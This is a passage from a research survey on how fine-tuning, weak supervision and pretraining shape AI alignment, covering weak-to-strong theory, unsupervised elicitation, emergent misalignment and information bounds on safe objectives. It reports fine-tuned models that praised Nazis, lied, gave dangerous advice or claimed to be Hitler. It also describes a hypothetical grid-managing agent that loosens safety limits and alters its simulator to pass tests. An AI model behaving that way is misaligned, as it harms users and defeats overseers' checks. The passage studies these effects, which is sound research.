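Developers can measure the disagreement without any correct labels, so the result looks useful for preferences. In experiments with synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the disagreement. However, the theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth. Suppose the true scores had been 9, 5, 4 and 2, because the overseer cares about something other than length. The teacher would have been perfect, and the same student, with the same disagreement of 2.5, would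 have been worse by 2.5. A more general version of the theorem allows for a student that can only get near the truth, but it adds an error term, and nobody knows how large that term is for preferences.

Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, using Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure disagreement. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the convexity requirement. They find that a student is more likely to gain when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the average of all the teachers that the same training data could have produced. Averaging removes mistakes peculiar to one teacher but not mistakes they all share.

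### Correction by neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can outperform its teacher by where the teacher's wrong labels fall. (This is a different Lang from the one who studied deceptive inflation.) In their example, the teacher is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A review that complains of an incredible waste of money gets the wrong label. But many similar complaints get the right one, and a student that gives similar reviews similar labels can't copy the mistake without also getting some of those wrong.

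Two reviews count as neighbours if one could be a paraphrase of the other. Let α be the share of wrong labels among the reviews of one class, such as the negative ones, which must be below half. Let c measure how well the right and wrong labels are mixed: roughly, any large group of correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least c times as large a share of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that gives all neighbours the same answer and fits the labels reasonably well, the theorem becomes

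student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c).

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 20% of all the labels and c = 1, the student's error is at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or 10%, which is half the teacher's. If c = 0, the bound is 40%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. c is 0 when the teacher mislabels a whole kind of case, such as every review of a silent film, because the neighbours of a wrong label are then wrong too. As with the cluster assumption, the guarantee depends on whether similar cases should have the same label.

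The researchers trained a simple classifier on a pretrained network's representation of each review, and estimated c by generating paraphrases. These are its worst results in five runs, on reviews that the rule had labelled:

| Reviews | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, in line with the calculated bounds. It also did much better than chance on reviews the rule had skipped, with error rates of 16% and 29%. Estimating c requires knowing which labels are wrong, so developers can use it to explain why a method worked in a test, but not to decide whether to trust a teacher whose mistakes they can't see.

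### Does the student need to be stronger?

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations give the student greater capacity, penalize its complexity more strongly, or stop its training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper examines whether a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. In its first setting, both models are linear, with the same number of parameters and the same training rule, and the student trains until it fits the teacher's labels perfectly. But it has too few labelled examples to determine all its parameters, so it can't reproduce the teacher exactly. It outperforms the teacher if what it fails to copy is mostly error. With enough varied examples, it would recover the teacher's parameters exactly and perform no better.

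The effect of more data is more complicated in networks that learn their own features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses such a student network trained on a simpler teacher's labels. When data are scarce, the student fits all the labels, and the number of labels determines whether this does harm. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but overtraining can then make the student worse, much as in the OpenAI experiments.

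*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) examines how much a student can improve on its teacher in networks where only the last layer learns and the student is wider than the teacher. For one family of targets, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. This quadratic rate matches a general lower bound on the student's error proved by Medvedev and colleagues. With other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller, and in some cases there is none. The networks are highly simplified and the target is known, so the quadratic rate may not hold for language models.

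### Labels from the model itself

If most of the useful information comes from pretraining, developers may not need the teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) test this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples, and developers fine-tune it on its own labels.

ICM looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For each example, it hides the label and computes the probability that the model gives that label after seeing all the others. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the labels' mutual predictability. Giving every example the same label would score well on this measure, so the algorithm also counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A":

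score = weight × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, favouring unlabelled examples that could contradict existing labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
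4. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the pair and take the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and declines as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2.

Wen and colleagues tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), pairs of replies to a user's request (Alpaca), and pairs of blog posts where the task was to tell which one a man had written. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and, for comparison, on other labels.

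| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | With comparison labels | With labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| Misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Preferred reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% |

On the first three tasks, the model did nearly as well without correct labels as with them. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts. Human labels for 48 training examples were right 53.8% of the time. Together, those labels contained about 0.2 bits of information and, as expected, were of little use.

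ICM's lead on preferred replies is less secure. The test set had 933 pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Each human training label also came from one person, while the test answers were the majority verdicts of four people. ICM may therefore have agreed with the majority more often because it avoided individual labelers' mistakes, not because it had learned more about what people want.

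The researchers then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had reported that an assistant based on a smaller model beat its human-supervised counterpart. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, judged the later test, so any preferences it shared with Claude 4 Sonnet but not with people would have raised the score.

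ICM does use some human input, since its prompt is to judge which reply is more "helpful, harmless, and honest". A written instruction like this counts as a label here, though a very short one, and pretraining has to supply the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the whole process as semi-supervised. In its account, labels with high joint probability under the pretrained model have a short description in terms of that model. If the model gives each new label a 90% probability based on the earlier ones, 1,000 labels take only about 152 bits to describe, compared with 1,000 bits for 1,000 coin tosses. ICM is therefore searching for something like the short address discussed in the previous section, and it may settle on a concept that has a short address but isn't the one the overseer wants.

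### A taste for the sun

Wen and colleagues built a task to show this limit. They imagined an overseer who likes poems about the sun, and created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They then asked the model which poem in each pair was better, without telling it about her preference. ICM did no better than guessing. No method could have done better with the same data, because nothing in the data indicated that she liked the sun, though one sentence from her saying so would have been enough.

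A more worrying failure can occur when the prompt names the right concept but another is more prominent in the data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ICM-style methods and others on datasets designed to mislead them, and none performed reliably. In the full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they added a second feature to the mathematics problems that the labels could follow instead of correctness. When that feature was sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. With punctuation, most lost less than 5, and with grammatical tense, less than 2. The researchers suspect that sycophancy is more prominent in the model. Most methods followed the most prominent feature regardless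 of the prompt, which was the only indication of what the overseer wanted.

### When there is no answer key

Mathematics problems have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's approval, but tests of preference learning are usually scored against more human judgements, which limits what they can show. Suppose everyone who labels a test set approves the same wrong answers in 5% of cases. A student that always chose what people really want would score 95%, while one that predicted the labellers' verdicts, mistakes included, would score 100%. A high PGR on that test could therefore mean the student had learned to predict approval, and a lower one could mean it had corrected its teachers' mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements and acknowledges that correct answers are hard to establish there because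 people hold different moral views.

The evidence from tasks with known answers carries over best to preferences that most people share and often write about, where the overseer's mistakes are scattered. It is much weaker for one person's unusual tastes and for mistakes that many people share. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models, which would help fill this gap. Adults could supply the correct answers, and the children's mistakes would be human ones. The experiment would show whether a model copies mistakes that adults can recognise, but nobody could check whether it copies mistakes that adults miss.

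## How far does a small amount of fine-tuning generalise?

A model that can label its own training data, as Wen and colleagues' models did, must have learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so fine-tuning might only have to bring it out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 requests and replies, when other developers were using thousands or millions of examples. The team used no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves.

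Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. GPT-4 and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A fairer comparison is with Alpaca, because Zhou and colleagues built their version of it from the same pretrained model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA's replies to Alpaca's.

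The LIMA paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. LIMA's results fit the hypothesis, but its 1,000 fine-tuning examples contain more information than their number suggests. They total about 750,000 tokens, or about 750,000 bits at Thinking Machines' estimate of 1 bit per token. That is about as much information as four million comparisons by an overseer who is right 75% of the time. Most of those bits must concern the subject matter of the replies, such as how to cook an omelette, rather than what makes a reply good.

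LIMA learned caution less reliably than style. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. It replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit.

### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

Later researchers disputed the hypothesis. Some found that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a small amount of fine-tuning, and others found that adjusting only a model's output layer isn't enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to the lack of a definition. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model, whose size doesn't count towards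 that length. This measure is close to K(objective | world model) in the pointing argument, with a target score in place of an exact objective.

To find short programs, they tried putting a prompt, a set of training examples or some extra parameters into a Python script. They compressed the text using the model's predictions, so text to which the model already assigns a high probability takes very few bits.

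Without an added program, the pretrained models solved at most 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 545 characters of plain text, raised the score of one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another program of similar length greatly improved a smaller model's translations from English into French. But the best scores on following instructions took about 10 million bits, and one model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, since a few thousand bits can bring most of the gain but the rest can take millions or billions.

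These lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program might exist. They also leave out the work of finding the program, which may involve testing many candidates on labelled problems. All three tasks have a fixed scoring rule, so the results don't show how many bits it takes to make a model do what its overseer wants.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

If a small dataset can bring out abilities that it doesn't contain, it may also bring out behaviour that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied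 about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

The original study had two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) report the original rates for insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the controls and added a test.

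| Model | Fine-tuning data | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 8 selected questions | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Original study's questions | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for teaching | 8 selected questions | Near 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code for teaching | The same 8, worded like a teacher's request | 7.1% |
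| GPT-4o | Insecure code for teaching | The same 8, worded like a teacher's request | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Secure code | The same 8, with either wording | Near 0% |

Many models don't show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only two, both very large, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four large models, and insecure code made all four less aligned. Since the same code affects models so differently, much of the outcome must depend on what the model was like beforehand.

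### Why the teaching request matters

The teaching control is the most informative part of the study because the assistant's code is the same in both versions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original. Both groups learned the narrow habit, but only the models trained on the original became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The difference lies in what the code implies about its author, who probably means harm when slipping a flaw into a stranger's program but is being helpful when writing a flawed example for a teacher.

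*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an "inference" account, in which the model treats bad data as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating. The original dataset fits both an author who is harmful in general and one who is harmful only when writing code. Both predict the same insecure code, so the 6,000 examples don't change the relative odds the model learned in pretraining. Those odds may well favour general harmfulness, since characters in pretraining text who secretly sabotage other people's work are seldom kind in other situations.

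On this account, bad data from other fields should be evidence against the narrow description. Consistent with this, the paper found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased broad misalignment.

Good data from other fields should have the opposite effect, because it rules out general harmfulness but not the narrow kind. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings. They also trained a model on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored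 on a fishing trip.

The 7.1% in the table shows that even the teaching request doesn't eliminate the problem. Models can also respond to the wording of an instruction instead of its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. To give the model an innocent reason for these answers, they used a training prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without that prompt, but nearly always did when tested with it. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

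### Where the broad behaviour comes from

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect without training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. A model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct answers about the same subjects did not have this effect.

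A language model had been told to write the bad answers, so they might have contained subtle signs of malice that GPT-4o could copy. Wang and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model wrote its own answers and received a higher score for wrong ones. Scores carry far less information than text, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. The researchers conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

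They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features. In pretraining text, one feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

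*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* offers some support, since the models that started out best aligned tended to worsen more, though they also had more room to worsen. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion also doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the same insecure code does less harm when a teacher asks for the code in the training examples.

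Other evidence also suggests that the pretrained model influences the direction of the change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) varied the pretraining data, using artificial tasks with aligned and misaligned versions. As the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the effect of narrow fine-tuning on a hard task spread almost twice as far, relative to its effect on that task. On an easy task, the share made little difference.

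A small amount of good data can reverse most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. After this, it gave almost no misaligned answers. However, Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment even after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. With the Python prompt, their model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

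### Pretraining on text about AI

If stories about villains can influence a model's behaviour, stories about AI systems might do so more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved well for one version and badly for the other.

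The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, told them to answer as an AI assistant, and offered a good and a bad action for each one. They had based the artificial documents on scenarios drawn from articles and held back another set drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
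| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was closer to random choice than to consistently choosing the bad option. Adding stories of bad behaviour barely changed that. Adding stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios.

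All four models then received the same fine-tuning, on over 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining included stories about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model whose pretraining included stories about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for fine-tuning to target. Adding the stories about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

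Although the researchers used the artificial documents in pretraining, the documents count as labels because they were made to teach the models. They were also a large dataset, about 5.5 billion tokens for each model. The comparison with the filtered version shows the effect of ordinary text, which was a difference of 14 to 18 points.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test, that their models are small and that they had the resources for only one training run of each version. Their fine-tuning also didn't target the risks in the scenarios, so a better-targeted dataset might have narrowed the gap. In a further experiment, training on text about good AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

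Most of the stories also fit the kind of model Hubinger worries about, one that behaves well only because doing so serves a later goal. Stories in which a system passes up many safe opportunities to misbehave would be evidence against this motive, but they could not rule out a system that is waiting for an opportunity no story describes.

### Reward models that keep their base model's values

Fine-tuning a reward model on human comparisons should bring it closer to what people want, whatever language model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how far this holds for ten leading reward models, each built from a language model in Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family.

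Researchers took questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data. The Llama version scored variants of "freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variants of "love" highest. Across all ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The pretrained language models already showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any fine-tuning.

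Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, using the same data and settings for Llama and Gemma. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another research group's models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a training method meant to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

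At 0.36 bits each, 100,000 comparisons carry up to 36,000 bits, but very few of them can have concerned the relative value of freedom and love. Where the comparisons provided little information, the reward models kept the preferences they had started with. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data, which suggests the cause was a shortage of relevant labels rather than non-identifiability. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the results don't show which family was closer to what the annotators wanted. But at most one of two conflicting rankings can match any one person's preferences, and the developers' labels did not distinguish between them.

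The training method can also affect how far a trait spreads beyond the subject a model was trained on. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait in that subject and in others. On a suitable scale, the two rates fell close to a single line for both Llama and Qwen models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so when these changes made the trait spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned it less well. But models fine-tuned only in their later layers learned unsafe behaviour in the narrow training subject and showed less of it elsewhere.

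Narrow labels can therefore change a model's behaviour far outside the cases they cover, but they don't determine the direction or extent of that change, which depend on the inductive bias the model gets from pretraining and the fine-tuning method. Developers can look for unwanted changes by testing the model on other cases, but the standard questions would not have revealed the misalignment that appeared when Dubiński and colleagues asked for a Python string.

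## How much information would a safe objective need?

Testing reveals only the unwanted behaviour that someone thinks to test for, so developers would like to give a system an objective that stays safe however well the system pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how many bits about the overseer's wishes such an objective must contain, and concludes that the number is prohibitive for a very capable system. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion by counting the bits that people and AI systems must exchange to agree. Both results depend heavily on how human preferences are structured.

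### A message fixed in advance

In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an agent chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome. An outcome is a complete history, such as everything that will happen on a power grid. The true reward, U, is the overseer's intent and gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent never observes U and maximises a proxy reward instead.

The overseer conveys her intent in a message of k bits, and the agent builds the proxy from that message, so the proxy contains at most k bits of information about U. Letting the message length vary hardly helps. If the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, a variable-length message saves at most about 23 bits on average.

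The agent will know its environment perfectly, but the overseer has to finish the message before anyone knows what that environment will be. She is like someone who leaves a note for a house-sitter and can't be phoned afterwards. The note has to cover burst pipes, power cuts and lost keys, although most of these won't happen.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an average true reward below a threshold, which they set between two values. The first is the best average true reward from an uninformed policy. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call this the contemporary value, because the world stays roughly as it is. The second, the primordial value, is the best average true reward from an uninformed reward function, and they expect it to be much lower. A very capable robot that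 maximises an arbitrary reward, such as random scores for camera images, might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

Their example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid. If it takes random actions, nobody will accept its code and the grid will run as before. Suppose instead that a highly capable agent gets a reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The overseer could rule out both tricks once she knew about them, but there may be too many others to list.

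### The bound and its proof

Let v be the safety threshold and b the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent gets in that case. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let a be the greatest attainability of any outcome. If the agent's average true reward is at least v, then

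I(U; proxy) ≥ d(v, b)/a, where d(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability b. Here it is the minimum number of bits needed to raise a success rate from b to v. Raising it from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits.

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and a greatest attainability of one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is about the size of a short novel stored as plain text. Supplying that much information would take at least 6.5 million comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

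Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). With the same numbers, each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability one in a million, independently of all the others. The proof has six steps:

1. Deal all the outcomes at random into a million groups, then draw one group at random and let only its outcomes be attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.
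2. The overseer fixed the proxy before the draw. The proxy therefore already determines what the agent would choose from every group, namely the outcome with the highest proxy reward.
3. By the data processing inequality, these million choices together carry no more information about the true reward than the proxy does.
4. No outcome belongs to two groups, and the safety of one outcome reveals nothing about another. The total information is therefore at least the sum of what each choice carries about its own group.
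5. A choice made without any information is safe 1% of the time. If it is safe 50% of the time, it must carry at least 2.33 bits.
6. The success rate may differ between groups, but unevenness can't lower the total for a given average, because d is convex. The total is therefore at least 2.33 million bits.

Only one of the million choices ever matters, but the overseer doesn't know which. If she knew the group in advance, she could point to a safe outcome in it with about 7 bits. Instead, she needs what Marklund and colleagues call a contingency plan. She could go through the outcomes in an agreed order and list about 693,000 safe ones, using about 8 bits per entry to give the number of outcomes to skip. The agent would then have an even chance of finding an attainable outcome on the list. The list takes 5.6 million bits, so this simple method comes within a factor of three of the bound in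 this case.

### From kilobytes to terabytes

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would total at least a million terabytes. The gap between this figure and 290 kilobytes comes almost entirely from how rare safe outcomes are, as the table shows for a threshold of 0.5 in the simple case.

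| Share of outcomes that are safe | Greatest attainability | Bits the proxy needs | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 290 bytes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 9 million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 9 billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | 1 in a million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes |

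Identifying a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one completely. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, 7 bits can identify a safe one, even if a full description of it would take an enormous number of bits. The two numbers are similar only if nearly every detail of the description matters for safety. Each yes-or-no detail that could go either way without making the outcome unsafe, such as the order of two entries in a log, reduces the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome by one.

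The estimate has some basis, because hardly any random strings of a trillion characters are logs of a working power grid. But a short rule can exclude nearly all the others. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules, because it assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

### Testing the conditions

Real preferences aren't independent across outcomes. An overseer who dislikes one history with a national blackout will also dislike the same history with a single character changed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that a is now the greatest attainability of any group.

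They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. Suppose policies have deterministic outcomes, and in any environment either all the histories in a group are attainable or none are. Then a group is attainable exactly when each of its members is, so a plan that needed millions of outcomes now needs millions of groups.

This is much less plausible for broad groups. For example, the histories in which the grid has no blackouts include some with a wet summer and some with a dry one, and the agent can't choose the weather. In a dry year it can't attain any of the wet histories, but it can still attain the group. The multiplier also can't exceed the number of groups. Every policy leads to some group, so with 1,000 groups at least one must have an attainability of 1/1,000 or more, which limits the multiplier to 1,000. A multiplier in the millions requires millions of groups with unrelated values.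 Whether human preferences are that fragmented is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. This still allows random behaviour to tend to be harmless, because the assumption concerns only which outcomes an agent could bring about, not which policies lead to them. But people have spent a long time making good outcomes easy to reach, as with the unbroken vase in Alice's room. If attainable outcomes were safe 10% of the time instead of 1%, the bound would fall by about two thirds. Attainable outcomes could also be less safe than the theorem assumes, since breaking a vase takes less skill than making one.

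There may also be little room for a threshold between the primordial and contemporary values. The primordial value is the best result from any reward function chosen without information, and some of these functions would make an agent very cautious. One of them gives 1 if the agent switches itself off immediately and 0 otherwise. A capable agent with this reward would probably switch itself off and leave the world about as good as before, unless it took drastic steps to make sure it stayed off. The primordial value would then be close to the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues distinguish "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on outcomes, from rewards that judge the agent's actions, such as a reward for imitating people. Their theorem covers only the consequentialist kind. The distinction is less clear, however, when the outcome is a history that includes a log of the agent's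 actions.

### Does an objective learned from text qualify?

The last condition is that the proxy depends on the environment only through the true reward. Someone who already knew what the overseer wanted would learn nothing more about the environment by studying the proxy.

A reward model built from a pretrained language model doesn't meet this condition. It has learned from text about power stations, weather and software as well as text about what people like, so it contains facts about the world that aren't preferences. In the simple case, if these facts narrow the million possible groups to 1,000, the overseer has to plan for only those, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. Pretraining may not narrow the possibilities this much, though, because the relevant possibilities are those a very capable agent could bring about, and the text won't describe any options that nobody has thought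 of.

The theorem limits the total information about U in the proxy, whatever its source, so pretraining text can supply some of that information. At 1 bit per token, the text that Tice and colleagues used to pretrain each of their models contains over 200,000 times the example's 2.3 million bits, although most of that information has nothing to do with preferences.

Marklund and colleagues allow the designer to write the proxy as code or learn it from human feedback, as long as this happens before the agent learns about its environment. They mention learning what the designer wants directly from the environment as one of several ways to avoid the problem, along with updating the reward during deployment. They claim in the abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial pipelines produce. This claim is broader than the theorem, since those pipelines normally start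 with pretraining, which can teach the agent about its environment before the proxy is specified.

### A weaker optimiser can manage with less

The bound applies to an agent that finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a more limited agent can benefit from a proxy with arbitrarily few bits, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

The limited agent starts with an even mixture of policies that all looked equally good in advance, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. It ends up choosing each policy with a probability proportional to

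(starting probability) × e^(λ × proxy reward),

where λ measures the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, it approaches the single-minded maximiser of the earlier theorem.

The proof uses a proxy made by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise. Scaling the reward down further reduces the number of bits the proxy carries about it, but better policies still score slightly higher on average. Raising λ slightly above zero therefore increases the average true reward, as long as the policies differ in value.

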